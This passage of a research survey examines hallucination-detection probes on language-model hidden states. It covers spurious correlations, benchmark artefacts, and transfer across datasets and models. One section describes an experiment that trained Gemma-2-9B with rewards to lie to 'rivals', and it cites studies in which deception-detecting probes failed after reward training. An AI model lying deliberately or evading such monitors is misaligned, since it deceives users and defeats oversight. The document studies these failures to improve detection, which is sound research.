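Even with perfect labels, a probe may learn something other than truth if the two always go together in the training data. Negation gives a simple example. Suppose a training set contains only plain statements such as the first two below:

| Sentence | True | True and free of negation | Names a matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
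| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no | no |

All three properties fit the first two sentences equally well, so the training data doesn't favor any of them. On the negated sentences, a probe for truth would have an AUROC of 1. A probe for "true and free of negation" would give both sentences the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe for matching pairs would score the false sentence above the true one, for an AUROC of 0.

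Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) ran this test on SAPLMA, the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell trained to recognise true sentences. Dubanowska and colleagues report that negating the test sentences reduced its accuracy to chance. The second of the three properties would produce this result, but a mixture of the first and third could give the same average accuracy.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no truth labels, had a similar problem. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. A direction that tracks whether a sentence contains "not" also meets that requirement, and the method tended to find this instead of one that tracks truth.

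True statements also tend to be ones that people often write and that the model would judge correct. Popular misconceptions are false, even though people often write them and the model may judge them correct, and the benchmark TruthfulQA contains many of them. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten sampled answers. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, so it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. The researchers attribute this to models repeating myths confidently, with little variation in their activations. This explanation seems incomplete because they fitted the probe to labels, so it could have learned to treat low variation as a sign of a false answer.

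Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the difference between what is true and what the model is supposed to say. In the experiment's game, the prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and a user asks for the value. The model should tell the truth to an "ally" and the opposite to a "rival". It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe cannot rely on the letter. On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe fitted only on these trials could be learning either one.

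Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe fitted on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The score of 0.006 might suggest that the model had hidden or lost the truth, but the arithmetic allows another reading. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the two labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so

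$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - A_{\text{truth}} = 0.994$$

The probe therefore detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Aliasing does not always lead to this result. Two other models learned to always give rivals the same answer, regardless of the flag, yet their probes fitted on ally data still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Testing a probe on more data of the same kind does not show whether it will work on other data. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that both classified new ally trials perfectly. On rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

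The game is much simpler than hallucination detection. The prompt contains the answer, so the probes may be reading a stored copy of it. The mixed training set also had about twice as many examples as the ally set. And the game involves deliberate falsehood, whereas most hallucinations occur without any instruction or reward for saying something false. But in any training set where a model's answers are usually right, a probe may learn what the model is about to assert instead of what is true. Such a probe will fail on confident errors, which are the cases that matter most.

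### A rule that uses only the type of task

RAGTruth shows how a dataset artefact can produce a good score. It contains 2,965 prompts, each with responses from six models, and covers three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). Annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of data-to-text responses, compared with 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for summaries.

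Dubanowska and colleagues used this difference to build a naive rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. For Llama-2-7B, the test set has 150 responses per task, and the published precision figures imply these counts:

| Task | Hallucinated | Sound | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | flag |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | pass |
| Summarisation | 51 | 99 | pass |
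| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.544. It wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.121. A yes/no rule gives many pairs of responses the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ordering, which leads to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} \approx 0.712$$

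On the same test set, the token version of ReDeEP, the detector that combines attention with feed-forward activity, scored 0.7325. SAPLMA scored 0.704 and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.714. None scored much higher than a rule that ignores the response.

ReDeEP's scores within each task are much lower than its overall scores:

| Model | Naive rule, all tasks | ReDeEP, all tasks | ReDeEP, data-to-text | ReDeEP, question answering | ReDeEP, summaries |
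|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 or 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

(The paper gives two values for the naive rule on Llama-3-8B.) The naive rule uses only the task type, so it would score exactly 0.5 within any single task. ReDeEP scores higher than that, mainly on question answering, so it captures some information beyond task type. On data-to-text with Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's ranking was worse than chance.

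The type of task is also easy to detect from the activations. A logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON (a format for structured data), with an AUROC of 1.0. A detector could therefore use the type of task. This result doesn't show that ReDeEP does so, but the per-task scores show that ReDeEP's overall result depends heavily on differences between tasks.

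Simple probes did somewhat better. Logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's hidden states scored 0.690 on question answering, 0.656 on data-to-text and 0.638 on summaries, but 0.795 on all three together. The hidden states therefore seem to carry a moderate signal within each task, and pooling the tasks makes that signal look much stronger.

### Artefacts in other benchmarks

Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for artefacts more widely, testing 22 detection methods on six datasets. They argue that four of the datasets (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set and a legal set) are unsuitable because the prompt includes both the correct answer and the hallucinated one, so a detector can tell the answers apart by their wording. They contrast these with RAGTruth and HaluBench, where they say the model writes freely.

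Putting both answers in the prompt is a choice of test format that HaluEval does not require. *aiXamine* (2025), which also uses HaluEval, describes each prompt as containing either a factual answer or a hallucinated one.

A control based on word similarity, used to measure the artefact, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. It compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. An answer copied from the reference matches it perfectly, so even a crude similarity measure can separate it from a hallucinated one. The control therefore shows that the two answers use different words, but not that a probe could identify the wrong one from the words alone.

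Better evidence comes from another experiment with DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, which uses the changes in hidden states between layers. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own, so the high score did not carry over to natural output. However, the second test changed the kind of error as well as the format, since it replaced ChatGPT's deliberate mistakes with the model's own. Lee and colleagues' pilot on TruthfulQA had a similar result.

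In *PARALLAX*, probes did best on the HaluBench dataset, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91. This score mostly measures how well the probes recognise prepared errors. Ravi and colleagues, who introduced HaluBench, assembled about 15,000 examples, of which 10,000 come from HaluEval. Another 4,000 come from four question-answering datasets, with half of the answers correct and half edited by GPT-4o to introduce an error. Only the 900 examples from RAGTruth, about 6%, contain natural hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu set out to avoid testing on prepared errors, but they treat the score as real detection because they believe that HaluBench contains freely generated answers.

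The reported results for RAGTruth are also inconsistent. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but the main table lists the activation-variance probe at 0.78 and another method at 0.39. The similarity control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the table and about 0.50 in a figure. DRIFT scores 0.55 on the medical dataset in one table and 0.89 in another. Other studies support the general warning about prepared answers, but the individual numbers are too unreliable to show how well any one method works.

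### Why results on RAGTruth conflict

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, using logistic regression on the hidden states of four models, none of which had written the responses. These scores look incompatible with *PARALLAX*, where similar probes scored about 0.47.

Who wrote the text cannot explain the gap, because in both studies the probes used the hidden states of a model processing other models' text. The main model in *PARALLAX*, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote none of RAGTruth's responses.

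The amount of training data is a more likely explanation. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400, after setting aside a fifth of their 500 for testing, while DRIFT has 49,164 features. Even with 15,090 examples, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes overfitted badly. With default settings and the whole hidden state, they scored up to 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised the test scores to between 0.879 and 0.894, and tuning the penalty on large weights worked slightly better. In an earlier comparison of layers, probes trained and tested within a set of 5,000 responses reached 0.733 to 0.803. That comparison used different test data, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the extra examples helped.

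A small test set also makes scores unstable. If the RAGTruth figures in *PARALLAX* come from the 100 held-out responses alone, a detector with no information would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62, so a weak but real signal could easily be mistaken for chance.

Rathmayr and colleagues got the 0.894 score by pooling three tasks and six generators with very different hallucination rates. In their test set, only 9.3% of GPT-4's responses contained hallucinations, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. They point out that pooling makes ranking easier. Their best probe averaged 0.859 when each task was scored separately and 0.857 when each generator was scored separately.

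Each of these averages controls for one factor but leaves the other in place. The counts that Niu and colleagues published make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose a rule never looks at a response's claims, and ranks responses only by how often their task and generator produce hallucinations across the whole corpus:

| Responses compared | What the rule uses | Rule | Probes in *Grounding Probes* |
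|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | task and generator | 0.84 | 0.879–0.894 |
| Data-to-text | generator | 0.85 | 0.861–0.880 |
| Question answering | generator | 0.73 | 0.858–0.870 |
| Summaries | generator | 0.78 | 0.770–0.838 |

The comparison is approximate, because the rule's scores cover all 17,790 responses and the probes' scores cover only the 2,700 in the test set, where hallucinations are less common. The table shows that the probes could get most of their overall score, and nearly all of their data-to-text score, by recognising GPT-4's style and rating its responses as less likely to contain hallucinations than Mistral's. It does not prove that they do this. For question answering, this would leave much of the score unexplained.

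The scores for single generators are further evidence of a real signal. The best probe scored between 0.811 and 0.916, while Dubanowska and colleagues' naive rule scored between 0.712 and 0.809. The most useful test would compare responses within one task and one generator. Dubanowska and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B, where logistic regression scored between 0.638 and 0.690. That probe had at most about 2,500 training responses, so more data might raise its score.

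Rathmayr and colleagues found that longer responses contain more hallucinations, and that length alone predicts them with an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only responses of similar length, the best probe's score fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance.

Reading hidden states added only a little to what the text already provides. LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations, scored 0.864 on the same test set. It did better than the best probe on data-to-text (0.897 against 0.880) and much worse on summaries (0.746 against 0.838). Averaging the two detectors' outputs gave a score of 0.924, so each catches errors the other misses.

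The studies conflict less than their headline scores suggest. Hidden states help predict RAGTruth's labels if the probe has thousands of training examples and some protection against overfitting. But a pooled score near 0.9 overstates how well the probe separates sound responses from hallucinated ones when both come from the same model doing the same task. The training and test labels also follow the same annotation rules, so a high score cannot show whether the probe has learned to recognize unsupported content or only to predict what RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark.

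### Transfer between datasets

Testing a probe on a different dataset can show whether it has learned something general. A probe fitted on one dataset should work on others if language models represent truth or support along one shared direction in their hidden states, and should fail if that direction depends on the task.

Dubanowska and colleagues found mostly failure. They trained detectors for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

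| Detector | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.485 |

A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so there was a signal to detect. ReDeEP's settings did not transfer well either. For Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on the Dolly dataset with settings chosen for Dolly, but 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

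Some of these results may exaggerate the failure. In several tests, the sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every response and had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This suggests the researchers calculated AUROC from yes/no decisions instead of the underlying scores. If a change of dataset pushes all the scores above the threshold, that calculation gives 0.5 even when the order of the scores is still informative. Logistic regression's AUROC figures are so close to its recall that they probably have the same problem. SAPLMA also transferred badly, but its figures do not show this pattern.

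The labels also differed between datasets. People labeled RAGTruth by whether the source supported the text, while Llama-3-70B labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. A detector could be good at predicting one kind of label and poor at predicting the other.

Rathmayr and colleagues got better results when they tested their RAGTruth probes on HaluEval without further training. AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. All are above chance, which is evidence for some shared signal. The high scores on question answering should be interpreted cautiously, since the TRIVIA+ study found that HaluEval's errors are unusually easy to recognise. The probes scored 0.770 to 0.838 on RAGTruth's summaries, so the drop on HaluEval's summaries is hard to reconcile with a single general direction.

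Changing the labels and the task format also reduced performance. Rathmayr and colleagues trained another set of probes on far more data, up to 428,619 answers labeled by word overlap with a reference answer. The prompts for these answers included no source text. On RAGTruth, these probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723, although differences in layer and numerical precision may explain part of the drop.

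*PARALLAX* reports some transfer scores well below 0.5. A DRIFT probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, and one trained on medical questions scored 0.327. A score this low means that the probe ranks answers by something related to the label, but in the wrong direction. For instance, hallucinated answers might be longer than sound ones in one dataset and shorter in another. Chance may also play a part, because both probes scored below 0.5 even on the datasets they were trained on.

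DRIFT achieved the best transfer result in *PARALLAX*, scoring 0.725 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval. Two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so DRIFT was largely tested on data from the same source as its training data. This overlap explains the result, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu take as evidence that probes transfer between datasets of the same format.

Research on lie detection has produced equally mixed results. Jayabahu cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes, trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, detected strategic deception in new settings with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar data after further training with rewards. Kumar (2026) found that narrow training data had caused a separate failure and fixed it by adding examples in more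 varied styles.

Overall, the evidence fits a partly shared signal better than a universal truth direction or a completely separate direction for each task. Azaria and Mitchell's probes worked on topics they had not been trained on, but all the sentences were short factual statements in a similar style. Lee and colleagues found almost perpendicular mean differences, but these do not rule out a shared signal, because two probes can give the most weight to features of their own datasets and still share a weaker signal. Kumar's repair suggests that more varied training data can help a probe to rely on the shared signal.

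## Applying one model's detector to another model

Researchers use "cross-model transfer" for two different procedures. In the first, they train a probe on model A's activations and apply it to model B's. In the second, they use model A as an observer, running text that B wrote through A and applying A's probe to A's activations. Probes moved to another model usually score close to chance, while observers often do almost as well on another model's text as on their own. Studies that seem to disagree about transfer have often tested different procedures.

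### Why a moved probe fails

A probe can fail on a new model even if that model separates sound and hallucinated answers perfectly. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and model A separates the classes along the first number while model B separates them along the second. Training on A produces a probe with the weights (1, 0):

| Answer | State in A | Probe's score | State in B | Probe's score |
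|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Hallucinated | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on model A but only 0.5 on model B, because it gives all of B's answers the same score. If B had used (−1, 0) for hallucinated answers, the probe would have ranked every pair in the wrong order. Both models make the same distinction, but their training doesn't force them to use the same direction for it. Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation implies that even two models with identical behavior could differ in this way.

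Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so two directions are very unlikely to match by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular.

A probe trained on one model often cannot take another model's hidden states as input, because they differ in size. In the four models that Rathmayr and colleagues used, each hidden state has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. The larger models do not always have more layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so layer 20 is just past the middle of the 3B model but well into the upper part of the 7B model. The numbering of attention heads is also arbitrary, so head 5 in one model may not do the same job as head 5 in another. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights does not change the layer's output.

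A detector trained on one model can fail on another even when their hidden states have the same length. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of probe on each of three models with about 8 billion parameters and hidden states of equal length (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B), using the model's answers to a mixture of seven benchmarks. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it gave a definite answer that did not match the reference, so "I don't know" was not a hallucination. All three kinds of probe did well on the model they were trained on and fell to near chance on the other two.

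A further comparison suggests that changing the model hurts detection more than changing the questions. When Deng and colleagues trained ordinary probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, using the same model throughout, the probes averaged between 0.637 and 0.680. When they kept the benchmarks the same and tested on an unfamiliar family of models, similar probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.518. The probes had learned something that carried over to new tasks, but only within one model's hidden states. The two tests used different training sets, so the two drops are only roughly comparable in size.

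### Features that might survive the move

One response is to look for quantities that do not depend on a model's coordinates. The distance between two tokens' hidden states is an example, because rotating the whole space leaves every distance unchanged. Deng and colleagues tested this idea on five pairs of models before building a full detector. They trained a small neural network on features from one model and applied it to another:

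| What the classifier used | AUROC on the other model |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of hidden-state numbers | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three kinds of relation together | 0.69–0.73 |

For comparison, perplexity scored about 0.63 in this test and semantic entropy about 0.75. Neither method needs a trained detector, so there is nothing to transfer from one model to another.

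The researchers attribute the improvement measured in these tests to relations that different models share, but their formula makes it doubtful that those relations alone explain it. For tokens, the formula computes the distance between each pair, gives less weight to pairs that are far apart in the text, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the hidden states, which is the classifier's only input. If model B were a rotated copy of model A, the distances would stay the same, but the average would rotate with the hidden states, and the classifier would fail just as it does on raw states.

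The features may also reflect something other than hallucination. As defined, the test trains the classifier on one model's answers to a set of questions and scores it on another model's answers to the same questions. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a classifier that recognised the questions could do better than chance without learning anything about the answers.

Deng and colleagues also measured how similarly two models arrange the same questions. For each question, they found the ten nearest others in each model's hidden states and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was 3% to 11% for raw states and 17% to 30% for token relations, compared with about 0.2% for random lists. If the two models' states differed only by a rotation, the overlap would be 100%. Some of the shortfall is because the models wrote different answers, but it is so large that real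 models probably differ by much more than a rotation.

### A detector trained to transfer

The full CHORD detector learns its relations from data. It first spreads each model's hidden-state numbers evenly over a longer vector and fills the gaps with zeros, so that every model's vectors have the same length. This does not align the directions of different models' vectors. The detector then cuts the vectors into blocks and treats every combination of layer, token and block as a point in a network. An attention mechanism combines the points using their positions, distances and cosine similarities, and a classifier converts the result into a score.

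Training simulates applying the detector to a new model. Each step sets aside one of the training models, updates the detector on the others, and favors updates that also improve its predictions on the model set aside. This discourages shortcuts that work for only one model.

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, and trained CHORD on two families and tested it on the third. CHORD ranked first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its average AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for InterrogateLLM, the best of the methods that need no training. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on the eight models, somewhat below its score in the earlier test.

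Most of that advantage depends on using both new parts together. The average fell to 0.708 without the attention mechanism and to 0.727 with ordinary training, so either version would have been about level with InterrogateLLM. The benefit also varied by task. CHORD scored 0.856 on choosing software tools and 0.830 on school mathematics, but only 0.734 on writing code, where InterrogateLLM scored 0.694.

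These results show that a detector can work on an unfamiliar model without any labeled answers from it. They do not cover the harder case where both the model and the task are new, because the training and test answers came from the same seven benchmarks. The comparison also omits the simple alternative of running the new model's answers through one of the training models and applying an ordinary probe to that model's activations.

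### Learning a map between two models

In the two-number example, swapping B's first and second numbers would make A's probe work perfectly on B. For real models, researchers can estimate a similar mapping from B's activations to A's if they have both models' activations on the same text.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWord*, did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They labeled a word as hallucinated if the image contradicted or did not support it. Two commercial models proposed the labels, and people reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Their method, OmniProbe, has four steps:

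1. Train a probe on the hidden states of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, using labeled answers that LLaVA wrote. Then freeze the probe.
2. Collect unlabeled answers from the new model and run them through LLaVA as well. Each word now has a hidden state in both models.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts LLaVA's hidden state for a word from the new model's.
4. At detection time, convert the new model's hidden states with the map and apply the frozen probe. LLaVA no longer has to run.

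If *u* is the new model's hidden state for a word and *z* is LLaVA's, shortened to 256 numbers, the third step chooses the matrix *W* that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{words}} \lVert W(u - \bar{u}) - (z - \bar{z}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where the bars mark averages and the last term is regularisation. The sum contains no hallucination labels, so the new model's answers need no annotation.

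Judged by AUROC, the map lost almost nothing. The table compares OmniProbe with probes of nearly the same design that had labeled answers from each model:

| Model | AUROC, own labels | AUROC, OmniProbe | F1, own labels | F1, OmniProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.552 | 0.530 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.936 | 0.930 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.531 | 0.472 |
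| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.541 | 0.421 |

On a fifth model, Qwen3.5-4B, OmniProbe reached an AUROC of 0.911 and an F1 of 0.478, but there was no probe trained on that model's own labels to compare it with.

The loss is larger in F1, especially for GLM. Only 6.4% of GLM's words were hallucinated, compared with 15.6% of LLaVA's, and OmniProbe kept the threshold chosen for LLaVA. The published recall and F1 imply that about 31% of the GLM words it flagged were hallucinated, compared with 49% for the probe that used GLM's own labels. Average precision also fell, from 0.462 to 0.360, so a new threshold would not recover all of the loss. This metric summarises performance over all thresholds and is sensitive to false alarms when errors are rare. AUROC changes little with this kind of loss because correct words are so common that a few percent of them can outnumber the hallucinated ones.

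Pairing the same words seems to be essential. A rival method, ComnHallu, instead lines up the main directions of variation in two models' hidden states. It requires hidden states of equal length, so it could be applied only to GLM, where its AUROC was 0.516, compared with 0.899 for OmniProbe. OmniProbe does not need many pairs. On another dataset, with five target models, 100 paired answers gave an average F1 of 0.785, 5,000 gave 0.848, and the full set of 80,667 gave 0.852. The dataset's builders had inserted errors into those answers, which may be why the F1 scores are much higher than those in the table.

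Lookback Lens, the detector based on attention to the source text, used a similar solution in 2024. Chuang and colleagues reported that a version trained on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on the 13-billion-parameter one. The models have 1,024 and 1,600 attention heads respectively, with no obvious correspondence between them, so the researchers ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to predict the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger model's. The classifier needed no retraining, but it did need this fitted conversion, and both models came from the same family.

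### Attention features without a map

Unlike the values in hidden states, attention weights have the same meaning in every model. For example, a weight of 30% on the image is the same share of a head's attention in any model. A detector that uses these shares might therefore work better than a hidden-state probe when applied to another model without retraining.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALMES* with two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Before the model names an object, their detector tries to predict whether that object will be absent from the image. For each token, it uses every head's share of attention on the image, arranged as a grid of 36 layers by 32 heads. It also uses four averages over the whole model: attention to the prompt, attention to the text generated so far, the balance of attention between text and image, and how widely the attention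 is spread.

The detectors moved without any adjustment, so the classifier matched heads by their position in the grid:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.913 | 12.9% |
| InternVL | Qwen | 0.800 | 34.2% |
| InternVL | InternVL | 0.905 | 19.9% |
| Qwen | InternVL | 0.857 | 33.6% |

The transferred detectors ranked examples far better than chance but raised many more false alarms. Much of their remaining ability to rank examples may come from the four averages, which do not depend on how a model numbers its heads. When Hu and colleagues trained detectors on the averages alone, without the grid, they scored 0.789 on Qwen and 0.817 on InternVL, not far below the transferred detectors' scores.

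This pair of models is also a favorable case because both appear to build on the same language model, Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 32 heads per layer. If so, head 5 in a given layer started out identical in both models, so it makes sense to match heads by position, which it would not for unrelated models.

### Observers

An observer avoids the problem of incompatible activations because it takes only text from the other model, and the probe receives hidden states only from the model it was trained on.

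Obeso and colleagues tested their detectors for invented names, dates and citations on text from other models. They used five models: two from the Llama family, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They trained each detector on its own model's answers, then used it to score answers from all five. A detector's AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text.

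A detector built on Mistral also did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. Labeled answers from one model can therefore be reused to train a detector on another, which avoids repeating annotation that required a commercial model with web search. However, the test covered only detectors built on Mistral.

These detectors combined probes with low-rank adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's weights that change how it processes text. The adapters partly specialised the model in finding invented entities, so the small losses may not apply to a plain linear probe on unmodified hidden states. All the labels also came from one annotation procedure. A person agreed with it on 84% of 50 sampled entities, so the detectors may share some of its mistakes, and these would carry over from one generator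 to another.

Detectors built on larger models scored higher whichever model wrote the text, but every detector scored lower on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states true facts that a small one does not know and so cannot recognise as true. They also note that larger models received larger adapters, which may explain part of their detectors' advantage.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained a linear probe together with a few vectors, usually three to ten, inserted into the input as if they were extra words. They left the model's weights unchanged. On trivia questions graded by string matching, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's detector on the model's own answers from 0.762 to 0.856.

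They then compared detectors built on three sizes of Qwen3, and separately tested two of these alongside one built on Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model. But the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, usually did better than the others on the same answers, whichever model had written them.

### An observer designed for the purpose

Rathmayr and colleagues designed their detector from the start to check answers from commercial models whose activations are not available. A separate observer model receives the source passages, the question and the finished response as plain text, and processes them in a single forward pass without generating any text. The detector averages the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer and applies logistic regression to the average.

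In cross-validation, averaging over the response gave an AUROC 0.100 to 0.123 higher than probing the second-to-last token alone. An error in the middle of a long response may have little effect on the activations at the end.

The probes for their main results had trained on responses from all six generators in the RAGTruth benchmark, so good scores on those generators did not show that a probe could handle a new one. The researchers therefore retrained with one generator left out at a time:

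- With the amount of training data held equal, leaving out the tested generator changed the average AUROC by only +0.002 to +0.004 across the four observers.
- Every source passage in RAGTruth has a response from all six generators. The probe could have learned about the test passages from the other five, so another version kept all test passages out of training. The average change was then −0.003, ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 for individual generators.
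- A control that reduced the training data without removing the generator changed the result by +0.001, so the smaller training set was not hiding a loss.

Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar generator lowers the detector's score by at most about 0.02. That bound applies to models like the six they tested, all from 2023. Newer models may make subtler mistakes.

With an observer model, the probe no longer depends on the generator, but it does depend on the observer. The researchers did not try moving a probe between observers, and they expect it would fail for the same reasons as any other moved probe. Even an accidental mismatch in numerical precision between training and testing lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

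An observer's answers can also fail to reflect what its hidden states contain. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of a response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. They used only one untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap. The probe was also trained on thousands of labeled examples, while the direct question used none.

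Shi and colleagues also built an observer, OmniDetect, by fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on labeled answers from five vision-language models. Its average F1 was 0.701 on those five and 0.645 on Qwen3.5-4B, whose labeled answers it had never seen. The drop is probably due to errors in Qwen3.5-4B's answers being harder to find rather than to poor transfer, because the F1 of Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had no training on any of these answers, fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.694 to 0.639.

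### Whose knowledge the detector uses

Detectors can also work on the activations of an observer, a model that reads text another model wrote. This suggests that much of the signal comes from how a model represents the text it reads, whoever wrote it. Early work had suggested instead that a model has some internal sign that its own statement is false.

The two explanations differ less than they seem to. In a standard transformer, a hidden state depends only on the model's weights and the text so far, so a model that processes its own answer after the same prompt computes the same hidden states as when it wrote the answer, apart from rounding. It keeps no separate record of whether it guessed. The generator's only advantage is its weights, which determine the facts it has stored and how close it came to choosing a different word.

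For example, suppose a model writes that Sony owns Beats Music after giving "Sony" a probability of 40% and "Apple" 35%. A probe on that model might detect the near tie. An observer model has no access to those probabilities, but if its own weights link Beats Music to Apple, its hidden states may register a mismatch. An observer without information about Beats Music has little basis for detecting the error. If this account is right, larger observers should do better and text from larger generators should be harder to check, which is what Obeso and colleagues found.

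Results on RAGTruth are weaker evidence on this question because the observer receives the source text along with the response, and can compare the two without any information about the generator or the world. Detecting a false answer to a trivia question is a stricter test because the evidence has to come from the weights of either the observer or the generator.

OmniProbe also fits the reader explanation. Its map is trained to predict how LLaVA would represent another model's words, so the frozen probe receives an approximation of LLaVA's hidden states for those words. The high AUROCs mean that the other models' hidden states contain much of the information that LLaVA's would, in a form a linear map can extract. They do not show that the map captures information available only to the other models. Shi and colleagues do not report applying the frozen probe to LLaVA's actual hidden states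 for the other models' answers, which would have been an obvious check.

Some evidence also suggests that the activations of the model that wrote an answer carry information that another model's activations lack. The clearest evidence is from Mrykhin and Malykh, who found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers. The losses of 0.02 to 0.04 in Obeso and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. But both results compare one detector on different sets of answers, and some sets are harder than others. Each detector was also trained on its own model's answers, so it may have done better on them because it had learned their style. The Mistral test suggests that this familiarity helps little, at least for that model.

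Mrykhin and Malykh placed their detector at the end of the question, before there was any answer to read, and it beat an ordinary linear probe near the end of the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The detector could be picking up gaps in the generator's knowledge, but it could equally be picking up the difficulty of the question, which another model's hidden states might reflect just as well. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether one model's hidden states for a question predict another model's mistakes.

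None of these studies isolates the benefit of probing the generator, the model that wrote the answers, instead of another model. Doing so would require two models of similar size and knowledge, a set of answers written by one of them, and identical probes trained on each model's activations with the same labels. If the generator's probe did clearly better, the difference would measure how much the generator's own weights help in detecting its errors. The existing comparisons also vary model size, training text or answer difficulty. They support using a capable observer model when the generator's activations are unavailable, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost.

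## Refitting a method on a different architecture

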